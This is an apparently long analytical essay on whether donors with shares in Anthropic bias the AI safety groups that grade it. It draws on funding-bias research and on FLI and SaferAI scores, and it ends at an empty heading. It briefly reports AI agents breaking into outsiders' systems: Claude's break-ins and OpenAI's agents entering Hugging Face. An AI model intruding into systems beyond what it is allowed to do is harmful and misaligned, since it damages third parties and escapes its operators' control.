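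Barnes and Bero then controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review. Only a tobacco tie still predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of probabilities. At least 10 of the other reviews, which numbered at most 77, also called passive smoking harmless. That is at least 13 per cent, so even if every review by authors with ties had done so, they would have been at most about 7.7 times as likely to as the others.

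A ratio near 7 would still be much larger than Cochrane's 1.27, probably because deciding which studies to believe in a review requires more judgement than counting how many patients recovered. Groups that grade AI companies or assess their safety plans also make judgements of this kind.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how tobacco industry lawyers also sought out academics who already agreed with the industry, and funded work that blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Many of the reviewers may therefore have held their views before they were paid. Readers got a distorted picture either way, but the odds ratio doesn't measure how many reviewers changed their views because of the money.

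### Bond ratings and corporate charity

Medical studies seldom deal with share ownership. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found 135 guideline authors with conflicts of interest, of whom only 10 owned stock. Most had worked for companies as consultants, advisers, employees or speakers.

Finance offers a closer parallel. Moody's, which grades how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, became a listed company in 2000. From 2001 to 2010, two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5 per cent of it. They also owned large stakes in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's rated those companies' bonds more favourably than its competitors S&P and Fitch did.

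Moody's might have judged these companies more accurately than its competitors did, so Kedia and colleagues used its listing as a natural experiment. If Moody's and S&P gave a Berkshire company the same grade before 2000, but Moody's graded it half a step higher afterwards while the gap between their grades for other companies stayed the same, a long-standing difference in method could not explain the change. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), an earlier version of the work, found that the favour grew with the size of the investors' stake in the rated company and the time they had held it.

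Moody's told the Financial Times that ownership of its shares has "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings. The newspaper also reported that Moody's took an average of 71 days longer than S&P to downgrade bonds linked to its big shareholders. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* later estimated the ratings Berkshire's companies would have had if Moody's had not gone public, and also found that their actual ratings were inflated.

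This is good evidence that an evaluator can favour companies in which its backers own shares, even when those backers don't run the companies. But Berkshire and Davis also owned part of Moody's, whereas Tallinn and Moskovitz don't own the nonprofits they fund.

For nonprofits, the best evidence comes from corporate foundations. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched gifts from the foundations of large American companies with comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal regulators between 2003 and 2016. In the year after a gift, the nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on a rule that the donor company had commented on. Its comments were closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. Both findings held after the researchers allowed for how often, and how similarly, the same company and nonprofit usually commented.

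Bertrand and colleagues suggest that nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or that companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them on the rule under discussion. The second would require companies to time their gifts very precisely, which makes it somewhat less plausible as a full explanation. Giving to nonprofits that already agree would also mislead a regulator who thought they were independent. When a nonprofit that had recently received money from a company also commented on a rule, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment.

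### What researchers have measured in AI

In the best-known early count of company money in AI research, now several years old, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could establish the funding of 149 professors but not of another 118. Seventy-seven of the 149 (52 per cent) had received awards or grants from a large technology company, and the study counted OpenAI as one. The figure was 58 per cent for professors who had published on AI ethics, but their data give the same figure for everyone working on AI, so the companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists. The study did not test whether the money had changed anyone's findings.

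*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 28 per cent of 58,687 papers on language technology had an author from a company, rising to more than a third in 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) used the funding that papers acknowledge, and found that companies had funded 10 per cent of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. The second figure is lower at least partly because a company can employ an author without funding the paper, and because many authors leave out funders.

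Company research also gets more attention than academic research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies' papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, while academic ones averaged 22. The difference could reflect better computers, better researchers or better publicity, and it is not evidence of bias.

Disclosure is poor in the neighbouring field of social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* examined 295 papers in leading journals. Half had authors with recent ties to a social media company that the journals' disclosure rules would cover, but readers could find a tie in only a fifth of the papers. Among the papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had one of these ties. The study probably undercounts ties, because it relied on public records and could not detect unrestricted gifts or share ownership.

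The same study found that papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share false stories and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. In AI, *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies focus their safety research on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and do less research on problems that appear in use. Companies may choose such topics because they have unusual access to unreleased models, so the pattern alone doesn't show that they are avoiding embarrassment.

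None of these studies measures whether funded researchers criticise a company less than unfunded ones do. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would help answer that question. Even the effects of sponsoring conferences have been little studied, according to *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026).

These counts also miss the ties that matter most for AI safety. Gnewuch and colleagues treat a funder as industry only if it is neither public nor nonprofit, so a paper funded by the Good Ventures Foundation would count as free of industry money even if the foundation held shares in AI companies.

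### How far the comparison holds

The payer's interest differs a good deal from field to field:

| Field | Who pays | What the payer gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | The drug's maker | A good result for its product |
| Reviews of passive smoking | Tobacco companies | Doubt about the harm |
| Bond ratings | Borrowers, while the rating agency's owners also own some of them | Better grades |
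| Comments on regulations | A company's foundation | Support for the company's position |
| AI safety | Often a donor who owns part of an AI company | A higher share price, but also warnings that prevent a disaster |

The finding about study quality should carry over to AI safety, because money can influence which question a group asks or how it sums up the answer, even when its method is careful and openly described. Patterns in the choice of topics should carry over too, since donors choose grantees in every field. It would be unwise to assume, without checking, that AI safety groups disclose more than other researchers.

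Funding from AI safety donors may not bias research in the same direction as funding from drug companies. No drug company wants its best-selling drug withdrawn, but Tallinn wants a halt to training and Moskovitz wants a slowdown, so a grantee who tried to please either man might be too harsh on AI companies. Both men also own only small fractions of Anthropic, although Tallinn's stake is most of his fortune. The medical evidence fits Anthropic's founders and staff better, because they make the product and would be paying the people who judge it.

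These studies do not show how large the effect would be in AI safety. The ratio depends on what the sponsors wanted, how they chose researchers and how much room the work left for judgement, and it ranges from 1.15 in recent drug trials to perhaps 7 in reviews of passive smoking. For AI safety it could be below 1. Most of the studies also do not separate researchers who were influenced by the money from those whom sponsors picked because they already agreed. Experiments on who pays auditors can avoid this problem.

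A direct measurement would need many groups that judge the same companies, some with Anthropic-linked donors and some without. Suppose there were five of each, and three of the groups with such donors were mild about Anthropic, compared with two of the groups without. The risk ratio would be 1.5, but it could fall to 1 if a single group changed its judgment.

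## What funded groups say about Anthropic and its rivals

Groups that take money from Anthropic's shareholders usually rate Anthropic above its rivals, but they also give it poor marks and criticise it often, so any favouritism is hard to detect.

The two most detailed sets of grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit. Encode and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, comment on companies without grading them. The sums in the table are the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended from Tallinn's money in 2025.

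| Group | Donors with a stake | What they own | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (FLI), July 2026 | Musk, early on; Tallinn is a co-founder | Musk controls xAI; Tallinn has Anthropic shares | C+ | C | C | F |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | Tallinn, $311,000 | Anthropic shares | 34% | 33% | 20% | 16% |
| Encode | Tallinn, $516,000 | Anthropic shares | Its lawyer published nine complaints | Opposed its restructuring | – | – |
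| GovAI | Tallinn, $756,000 | Anthropic shares | Two researchers had mixed views of its safety policy | – | – | – |

These donors matter more to some groups than to others. FLI received far more from Vitalik Buterin in 2021 than it is known to have received from Musk, but $311,000 is presumably a lot of money for a small group like SaferAI.

### The AI Safety Index

FLI has published four editions of its index since November 2024. For the latest, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether outsiders test a model before release and how well the company protects whistleblowers. Seven outside reviewers read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw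 fit. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

The July 2025 scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the December scores come from the next edition. On FLI's scale, an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
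| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C in the latest edition, but its score fell by only 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3. Anthropic's score has hardly changed in a year, and its lead over OpenAI has shrunk from 0.54 to 0.38. Between March 2025 and May 2026, investors' valuation of Anthropic rose almost sixteenfold. If Tallinn's shares were leading FLI to grade Anthropic more generously, we might expect the lead to have grown, although OpenAI may have improved more.

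Musk's early gifts to FLI have helped xAI even less. Its score on FLI's index has fallen by almost half since July 2025, and it did not answer the latest survey, though it had answered every earlier one.

The reviewers for the latest edition were:

- Stuart Russell of Berkeley
- David Krueger of the University of Montreal
- Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison
- Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal
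- Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing
- Robert Trager of Oxford
- Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode

FLI says it picked them for their expertise and because they had no conflicts of interest. But in 2025 Tallinn's fund recommended a grant for Revanur's Encode and $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Trager directs. Trager also has a post at GovAI. Neither he nor Revanur is known to own Anthropic shares, so any conflict would come from wanting Tallinn to keep funding their organisations.

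FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether these two reviewers were kinder to Anthropic than the other five. As a rough estimate, if five reviewers graded every domain, and Revanur and Trager each gave Anthropic one full letter more than it deserved throughout, together they would have added 0.4 to its score. Without that, Anthropic would have 2.26, just behind OpenAI. Two generous reviewers could therefore change which company comes first, but they could not account for Anthropic's two-point lead over xAI.

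The reviewers' comments show little sign of generosity. They criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell said companies were now planning to release new systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

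### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI assesses only the document in which a company sets out its commitments for handling catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving more for a firm promise ("we will") than a vague one ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone who suspects favouritism can look up the passage and judge it again.

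| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 22% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 21% | 28% | 21% | 21% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 11% | 16% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 16% |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its score for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Without governance, OpenAI averages 33 per cent and Anthropic 29, so the order of the two companies depends on the choice to weight each part equally. FLI's ranking depends less on weighting, because Anthropic's letter grade equals or beats OpenAI's in all six domains.

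SaferAI has also criticized Anthropic. When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in October 2024, a SaferAI staff member complained that the company had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with vague descriptions, in effect asking people to trust it. In July 2025, SaferAI gave both Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower scores than it had in its first ratings in October 2024. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported SaferAI's conclusion that even companies that promote safety, such as Anthropic, were far from managing their risks well. Part of the drop may come from a change of method, since the first ratings used all of a company's public documents and the later ones used only its safety framework.

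Tallinn's advisers still recommended the $311,000 for SaferAI in the 2025 round, although it had already criticized Anthropic's new policy. The three advisers on the Freedom panel recommended $307,000 of that.

SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest involving G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. It helped G42 write its safety framework, then ranked that framework third of the twelve, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this in their paper, and readers can check the score against the published reasons.

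FLI and SaferAI agree about Anthropic, but their assessments are not fully independent. FLI took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. If SaferAI had overlooked a weakness in Anthropic's policy, FLI's reviewers might well have missed it too. FLI also used a list of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch, another grader that Tallinn funds.

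The graders disagree about other companies. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit promises and to AI Lab Watch also counting safety research. A company's rank can therefore change a lot with the criteria, even when the same donor has funded both graders.

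### Reactions to Anthropic's new policy

In February 2026 Anthropic gave these groups a reason to criticise it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had implied since 2023 that the company would pause development if it could not put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped that implied commitment. It also turned some of the strictest safeguards, including security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

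Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. An executive told TIME it made no sense to commit alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy. Many of the people judging it knew him or had once depended on Open Philanthropy's grants, so their reactions are also a test of whether friendship and gratitude soften criticism.

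Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI but wrote in their own names, gave one of the gentler responses in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction was "rather negative", but they became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was catching up without similar ones. They concluded that it was better to admit this than to keep a promise that Anthropic would not honour.

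Williams and Freund also criticized Anthropic, writing that dropping the promise made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse. Outside review of the new risk reports happens only in narrow circumstances, so for now the company will mostly be "grading its own homework". They thought that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

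The size of GovAI's recommended grant from Tallinn is weak evidence of a link between funding and what GovAI says. At $756,000, the grant was among the larger ones, but $696,000 of it was a matching pledge, and Tallinn's advisers recommended more than twice as much for MIRI, a far harsher critic.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped divide Tallinn's money in 2025 as one of the Freedom advisers, was harsher. In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said he appreciated the company's honesty but that it was basically giving up on hard commitments. In a second post, he agreed with TIME that the change meant Anthropic was dropping its flagship safety pledge.

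Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, said Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He meant that methods for assessing and reducing the risks were not keeping up with the models, which is more a diagnosis than a criticism of Anthropic. METR was more critical of the evidence in one of Anthropic's first risk reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that a key judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

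FLI's reviewers wanted Anthropic to reverse the change. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' view that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. On pausing, FLI's main recommendations were roughly as critical of Anthropic as of Google DeepMind, and more critical of Anthropic than of OpenAI. They tell Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" in almost the same terms as they use for Anthropic, while the recommendations for OpenAI and Meta don't mention pausing.

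FLI's reviewers raised their grade for Anthropic's safety framework from a C in July 2025 to a B- a year later, even though the company had dropped the promise. The increase looks generous, although Google DeepMind's grade rose just as much, from D+ to C, and OpenAI's rose from C to C+. The reviewers may have given Anthropic credit for the risk reports, which Williams and Freund also considered a real improvement.

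SaferAI had complained about this kind of change before Anthropic made it. Stelling and colleagues, who graded the previous version of Anthropic's policy, warned that several companies were measuring their risks relative to competitors', which could lower standards across the industry. They did not single out any company's donors or rivals.

These reactions can't be compared completely fairly, because Anthropic had promised more clearly than anyone else that it might stop, and so had more to take back. Critics tend to hold it to its own standard. The 2025 essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* did so, but it also described lapses at other companies that looked worse. Google published a safety report for its main model weeks late, and OpenAI, according to a newspaper report, cut its safety testing from months to days. The essay acknowledged that Anthropic had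 mostly avoided scandals.

### The break before the listing

In October 2026, about a month before Anthropic's shares began trading, Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer whom OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, published a list of nine complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reproduces the list. Several complaints were about Anthropic's speed, including its $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to improve AI. Others were about its new scaling policy and a second, weaker framework with no binding rules for models that Anthropic uses internally.

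Calvin also objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude's break-ins into outsiders' computers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later backed away from the letter. His last complaint was about a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

Encode, which has a grant from Tallinn, made these serious accusations against Anthropic when they were most awkward for the company. It had also fought OpenAI's restructuring the year before. If Tallinn's shares in Anthropic had influenced Encode, we would expect it to attack OpenAI and leave Anthropic alone.

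In a long reply to Calvin, Dario Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism almost every day. He accepted that it had handled some matters badly, including the letter and the draft bill, but argued that its costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed Calvin's list. He mentioned its support for California's SB 53, its strict filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of its Mythos model and its dispute with the Pentagon.

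If Amodei is right, Anthropic scores well because it does more, and an honest grader with no donors would also rank it first. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, so they show less about its character than Amodei suggests. This makes little difference to a grader, because good filters make a model safer whatever the company's reason for adding them.

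By the time of the listing, some prominent safety researchers had stopped treating Anthropic as an ally. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded the evaluation group Guidelight, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, spoke to protesters outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. Anthropic told Nolan that it was still trying to make companies compete on safety and remained true to its vision.

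At the time of this quarrel, in November 2026, Anthropic's founders and staff had hardly begun to give away the shares they had pledged, so anyone hoping for some of that money had a strong reason to be polite. The quarrel shows that the prospect of money did not silence the whole field, but it is less informative about groups that are applying for that money. Coxon and Adler are well-known former insiders with their own stories to tell, and a small nonprofit that kept its doubts to itself would not have appeared in the news.

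### Redwood's work for OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood's grant from Coefficient Giving links it indirectly to OpenAI's closest competitor, yet OpenAI let the group examine an embarrassing failure.

A year earlier, OpenAI's lawyers had been subpoenaing critics to find out who funded them, but OpenAI evidently did not see Redwood's funding as a reason to exclude it. OpenAI may not have had much choice, because few organisations can do this kind of work. It would also be hard to guess in advance which way Redwood might be biased, since its donors could gain a little from a harsh report on OpenAI, while Redwood itself would probably like to work with OpenAI again.

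### Other reasons for Anthropic's lead

Some differences between the companies are on record. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety document it had promised. xAI also removed specific danger thresholds from the final version of its framework, and Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic was the only one of the 12 companies to describe a post similar to a chief risk officer. A grader would have good reason to consider these differences regardless of who funded it.

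Companies also get better grades for being open. Both FLI and SaferAI depend mainly on what companies choose to publish, and FLI admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety from one that says little about it. A secretive company would do badly even if its safeguards were excellent. One of FLI's 37 indicators is whether a company answers its survey. Anthropic answers it and publishes a lot, which could raise its grade without any bias towards it. But openness also gives critics more to work with, as METR's remark about the 16 staff shows.

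The graders' beliefs could also affect the grades. One of FLI's indicators is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, which Anthropic's leaders often do. David Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering, would presumably mark the company down for the same statements. An indicator like this could tilt the grades in Anthropic's favor even if no donor owned shares in it.

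The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, lists efforts to restrict AI among Tallinn's priorities, so grantees who want to please him may be more critical of AI companies.

The last difficulty is that only three groups with a link to Tallinn have graded these companies in detail, and one of them uses evidence from the other two. A comparison group is also hard to find. Stanford University has rated companies on how open they are about their models, and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has compared what companies disclose about managing risks, but neither project assesses the same things as FLI.

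### How to test for bias

An experiment could avoid most of these problems by showing different graders the same conduct under different names. Researchers would write short, realistic accounts of things AI companies do, such as dropping a promise to pause or publishing a safety report three weeks late. They would put Anthropic's name on some copies and OpenAI's on others, then hand them out at random. Half of the graders would come from groups with Anthropic-linked donors and half from groups without them. The accounts would have to be invented, because experts would recognise Anthropic's real policies from the wording.

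Suppose the average grades, on FLI's scale, came out like this:

| Graders | Account names Anthropic | Same account names OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with Anthropic-linked donors | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Other groups | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

Everyone rates Anthropic slightly higher, probably because of its reputation. Groups with Anthropic-linked donors rate it a further 0.2 higher, which can't reflect a difference in conduct because the accounts they rate are identical. That 0.2 would be about half of Anthropic's present lead over OpenAI in FLI's index.

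Researchers would need about 2,000 grades, 500 in each of the four groups of results, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual standard of statistical significance. This assumes that grades for the same account typically vary by 0.8 of a letter. Collecting that many would take 100 people marking 20 accounts each, and FLI's panel has seven members. In practice, researchers would need more than 2,000 grades because one person's grades tend to resemble each other.

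Even a clear result would not show whether the grantees already favoured Anthropic before they received funding. Researchers could address this by testing applicants before the grant decisions and again a year later, then comparing those who received grants with those who narrowly missed out.

Neither FLI nor SaferAI has hidden companies' names from its graders in this way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises to pause, and a cheaper study could collect what funded and unfunded groups have already written about each change, black out the names of the companies and authors, and ask readers to rate how harsh each piece is. The readers would also need to rate how serious each change was, because otherwise Anthropic's clearer promise would make its critics look unfairly severe.

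## Who gets funded, and what insiders report

The groups that grade Anthropic already have funding, so their reports can't show whether a donor turned away harsher groups. Grant records and accounts from people who dealt with the funders can help answer that question.

### Coefficient Giving's share of the field

Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It gives no percentage, but other figures allow an estimate.

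The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted about $400 million of AI safety grants in 2025 from two funds in Coefficient's public database. Its estimates for the seven other funders that gave that year add up to $154 million, so Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the total. For 2026 the *Bulletin* forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient and $780 million from the others, which would cut Coefficient's share to 56 per cent. These totals omit Coefficient's unpublished grants, gifts by individuals, and spending by governments and AI companies. They also count some money twice, when one funder passes it to another.

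Coefficient's own figures suggest a lower share for 2024, about 22 to 37 per cent. It estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change ($9 billion to $15 billion in 2023) as to AI safety in 2024, which puts AI safety giving at $450 million to $750 million. Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and training people for the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), though that figure may leave out policy grants. For 2025, about 70 per cent is the better estimate because it rests on a count of actual grants, but it is a share of giving by the funders in the guide, not of all giving.

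A refusal from Coefficient therefore hurts a group much more than one from any other funder. Refusals are also getting harder to study. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research, and its staff complain in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that they get no promising applications for most of the work they want done. If a grants officer never approaches a critic of Anthropic, researchers have no rejected application to examine.

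### Research groups and campaigns for a halt

Coefficient's largest AI safety grants go to research. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. None of the grantees named in Coefficient's two posts campaigns for a halt to AI development.

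Those posts are showcases, and campaigns usually cost less than research. PauseAI US, which organises volunteers and protests in favour of a pause, has three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000. The Resolution grant is more than 360 times that budget.

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes nearly complete lists of the grants in its main rounds, which allows a fuller comparison. The middle column below covers 11 recipients in 2024 and 13 in 2025 that mainly test models or do technical safety research. It leaves out groups with mixed work, such as the Center for AI Safety.

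| SFF round | All grants | Research and testing | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $19.0m | about $2.6m | $54,000 |
| 2025 | $34.3m | about $6.4m | $1,607,000 |

MIRI is the only large recipient in either round that campaigns for a halt. Its award rose thirtyfold in a year, although most of the 2025 sum depended on matching gifts and MIRI may have asked for less in 2024. Tallinn's choices contributed to the rise. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the Freedom panel, which backed MIRI most strongly, to allocate $2 million to $4 million, but the panel ended up with $14 million. Since Tallinn decides how far to trust each adviser, he could have kept the panel to that estimate.

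His advisers still preferred to put additional money into research and testing. With another $15 million, they would have given METR $1.21 million, more than any other group, and MIRI $160,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of further opportunities.

PauseAI US and ControlAI, another group that campaigns against superhuman AI, appear in neither list. On Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, PauseAI US complained that "SFF main round did us dirty!" Its director has since named SFF among her funders, so PauseAI US probably received money in some other way. SFF makes small advance grants before a round ends, and Tallinn also gives through a separate committee that does not normally respond to proposals, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page explains.

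### Holly Elmore's accusation

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, spent about a decade in effective altruism before leaving a research job to campaign for an AI pause. Around the end of 2025, she wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause. She said she now knew it had done so "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She had earlier written, more vaguely, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that Open Philanthropy would not fund her group "for political reasons".

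Elmore is a reliable source on the refusal and on what the funder told her. She could not observe the motive, and her post cites no document or colleague to support her claim about it. Still, the claim isn't far-fetched, given Moskovitz's shares and Karnofsky's marriage. Muehlhauser, who was then also a director of Anthropic, would normally have handled a request to fund a campaign for a pause. That was a serious conflict of interest, even if it made no difference to the answer.

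The refusal itself is very weak evidence against Open Philanthropy, which refused most requests. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Open Philanthropy protects Anthropic by rejecting every pause campaign. If it would otherwise reject 90 per cent of these campaigns on ordinary grounds, a rejection should raise the reader's estimate only to about 22 per cent (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9)).

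Muehlhauser's stated views on AI suggest a different reason. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that he had thought since 2010 that if anyone built superintelligence under conditions close to today's, everyone would probably die or lose all power. He wanted people who were more certain of this to say so "loudly and repeatedly". But he credited most of the concrete progress on AI risk to dozens of people who had worked behind the scenes for years, and called public argument a small part of the work. Someone with these views could turn down a protest group without considering Anthropic.

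One reader of Elmore's post suggested that most people on both sides simply disagreed about a few uncertain estimates, such as how the public would receive a pause movement and how much useful safety work is possible inside AI companies. Elmore answered that the disagreement went deeper. In her view, effective altruists assume that AI safety means staying on good terms with the companies, partly because they trained for technical research, which carries the most status. This charge is more plausible than the one about serving Anthropic, and if she is right, her group would still be refused funding for much the same reasons even if Moskovitz sold all his shares.

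### Oliver Habryka's account and the replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, argued on the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) that Moskovitz's concern for his own reputation grew around mid-2023 or early 2024 and tightly restricted Open Philanthropy. According to Habryka, a project then had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

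The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined their invitation to record its own episode but sent a written response, which they read out at the end. Moskovitz had already objected to the word "reputation" in a 2024 forum discussion. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were also limited, and "more finite than capital", as quoted in the online comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He also felt responsible for what his grantees did, "reputationally or otherwise".

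Moskovitz's objection seems fair, but much of Habryka's claim still holds. Both men say that Good Ventures decides what to fund based on the donor's limits as well as a project's merits. Habryka has reason to be aggrieved, since Open Philanthropy had cut most of its support for Lightcone's work. His account is still much stronger than Elmore's because the funder has confirmed a good part of it.

Muehlhauser also confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre work on AI policy. He added that other donors had millions available for such work and that the shortage was of good projects. Habryka replied that Good Ventures supplied about 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so other donors could not make up for its absence. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, especially for his own team, and they did not settle the matter. In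 October 2025 Good Ventures said it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre groups, case by case.

Good Ventures also stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals in 2024, as a worker at an affected charity recalls in *Has your organisation lost funding*. Cutting research on shrimp welfare does not raise Anthropic's share price, so the decision shows that Moskovitz and Tuna's preferences can end funding for a whole subject even when doing so does not benefit their shareholding.

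Habryka does not seem to think ties to Anthropic are the main problem. He guessed that Open Philanthropy would probably have been good for the world if Karnofsky had kept running it, even though Karnofsky had the closest family link to Anthropic. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* he also criticised SFF, calling it "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows.

He also suspected that a group could lose its chance of a grant by criticising Moskovitz in public. His own experience is now some evidence against this. In 2026 he started a grant programme, Lightcone Commons, and its first funders include Moskovitz and Tallinn. But a well-known critic may risk less by criticising a funder than a small group that depends on its next grant.

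Muehlhauser responded to doubts about criticism of AI companies by publishing a list of such criticism from Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. Habryka questioned some of the names, and Muehlhauser agreed that he had listed two journalists by mistake, since Open Philanthropy had never funded their publication. The remaining examples show that grantees can criticise AI companies in public, but not how many others wanted to and kept quiet.

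### Which explanation fits best

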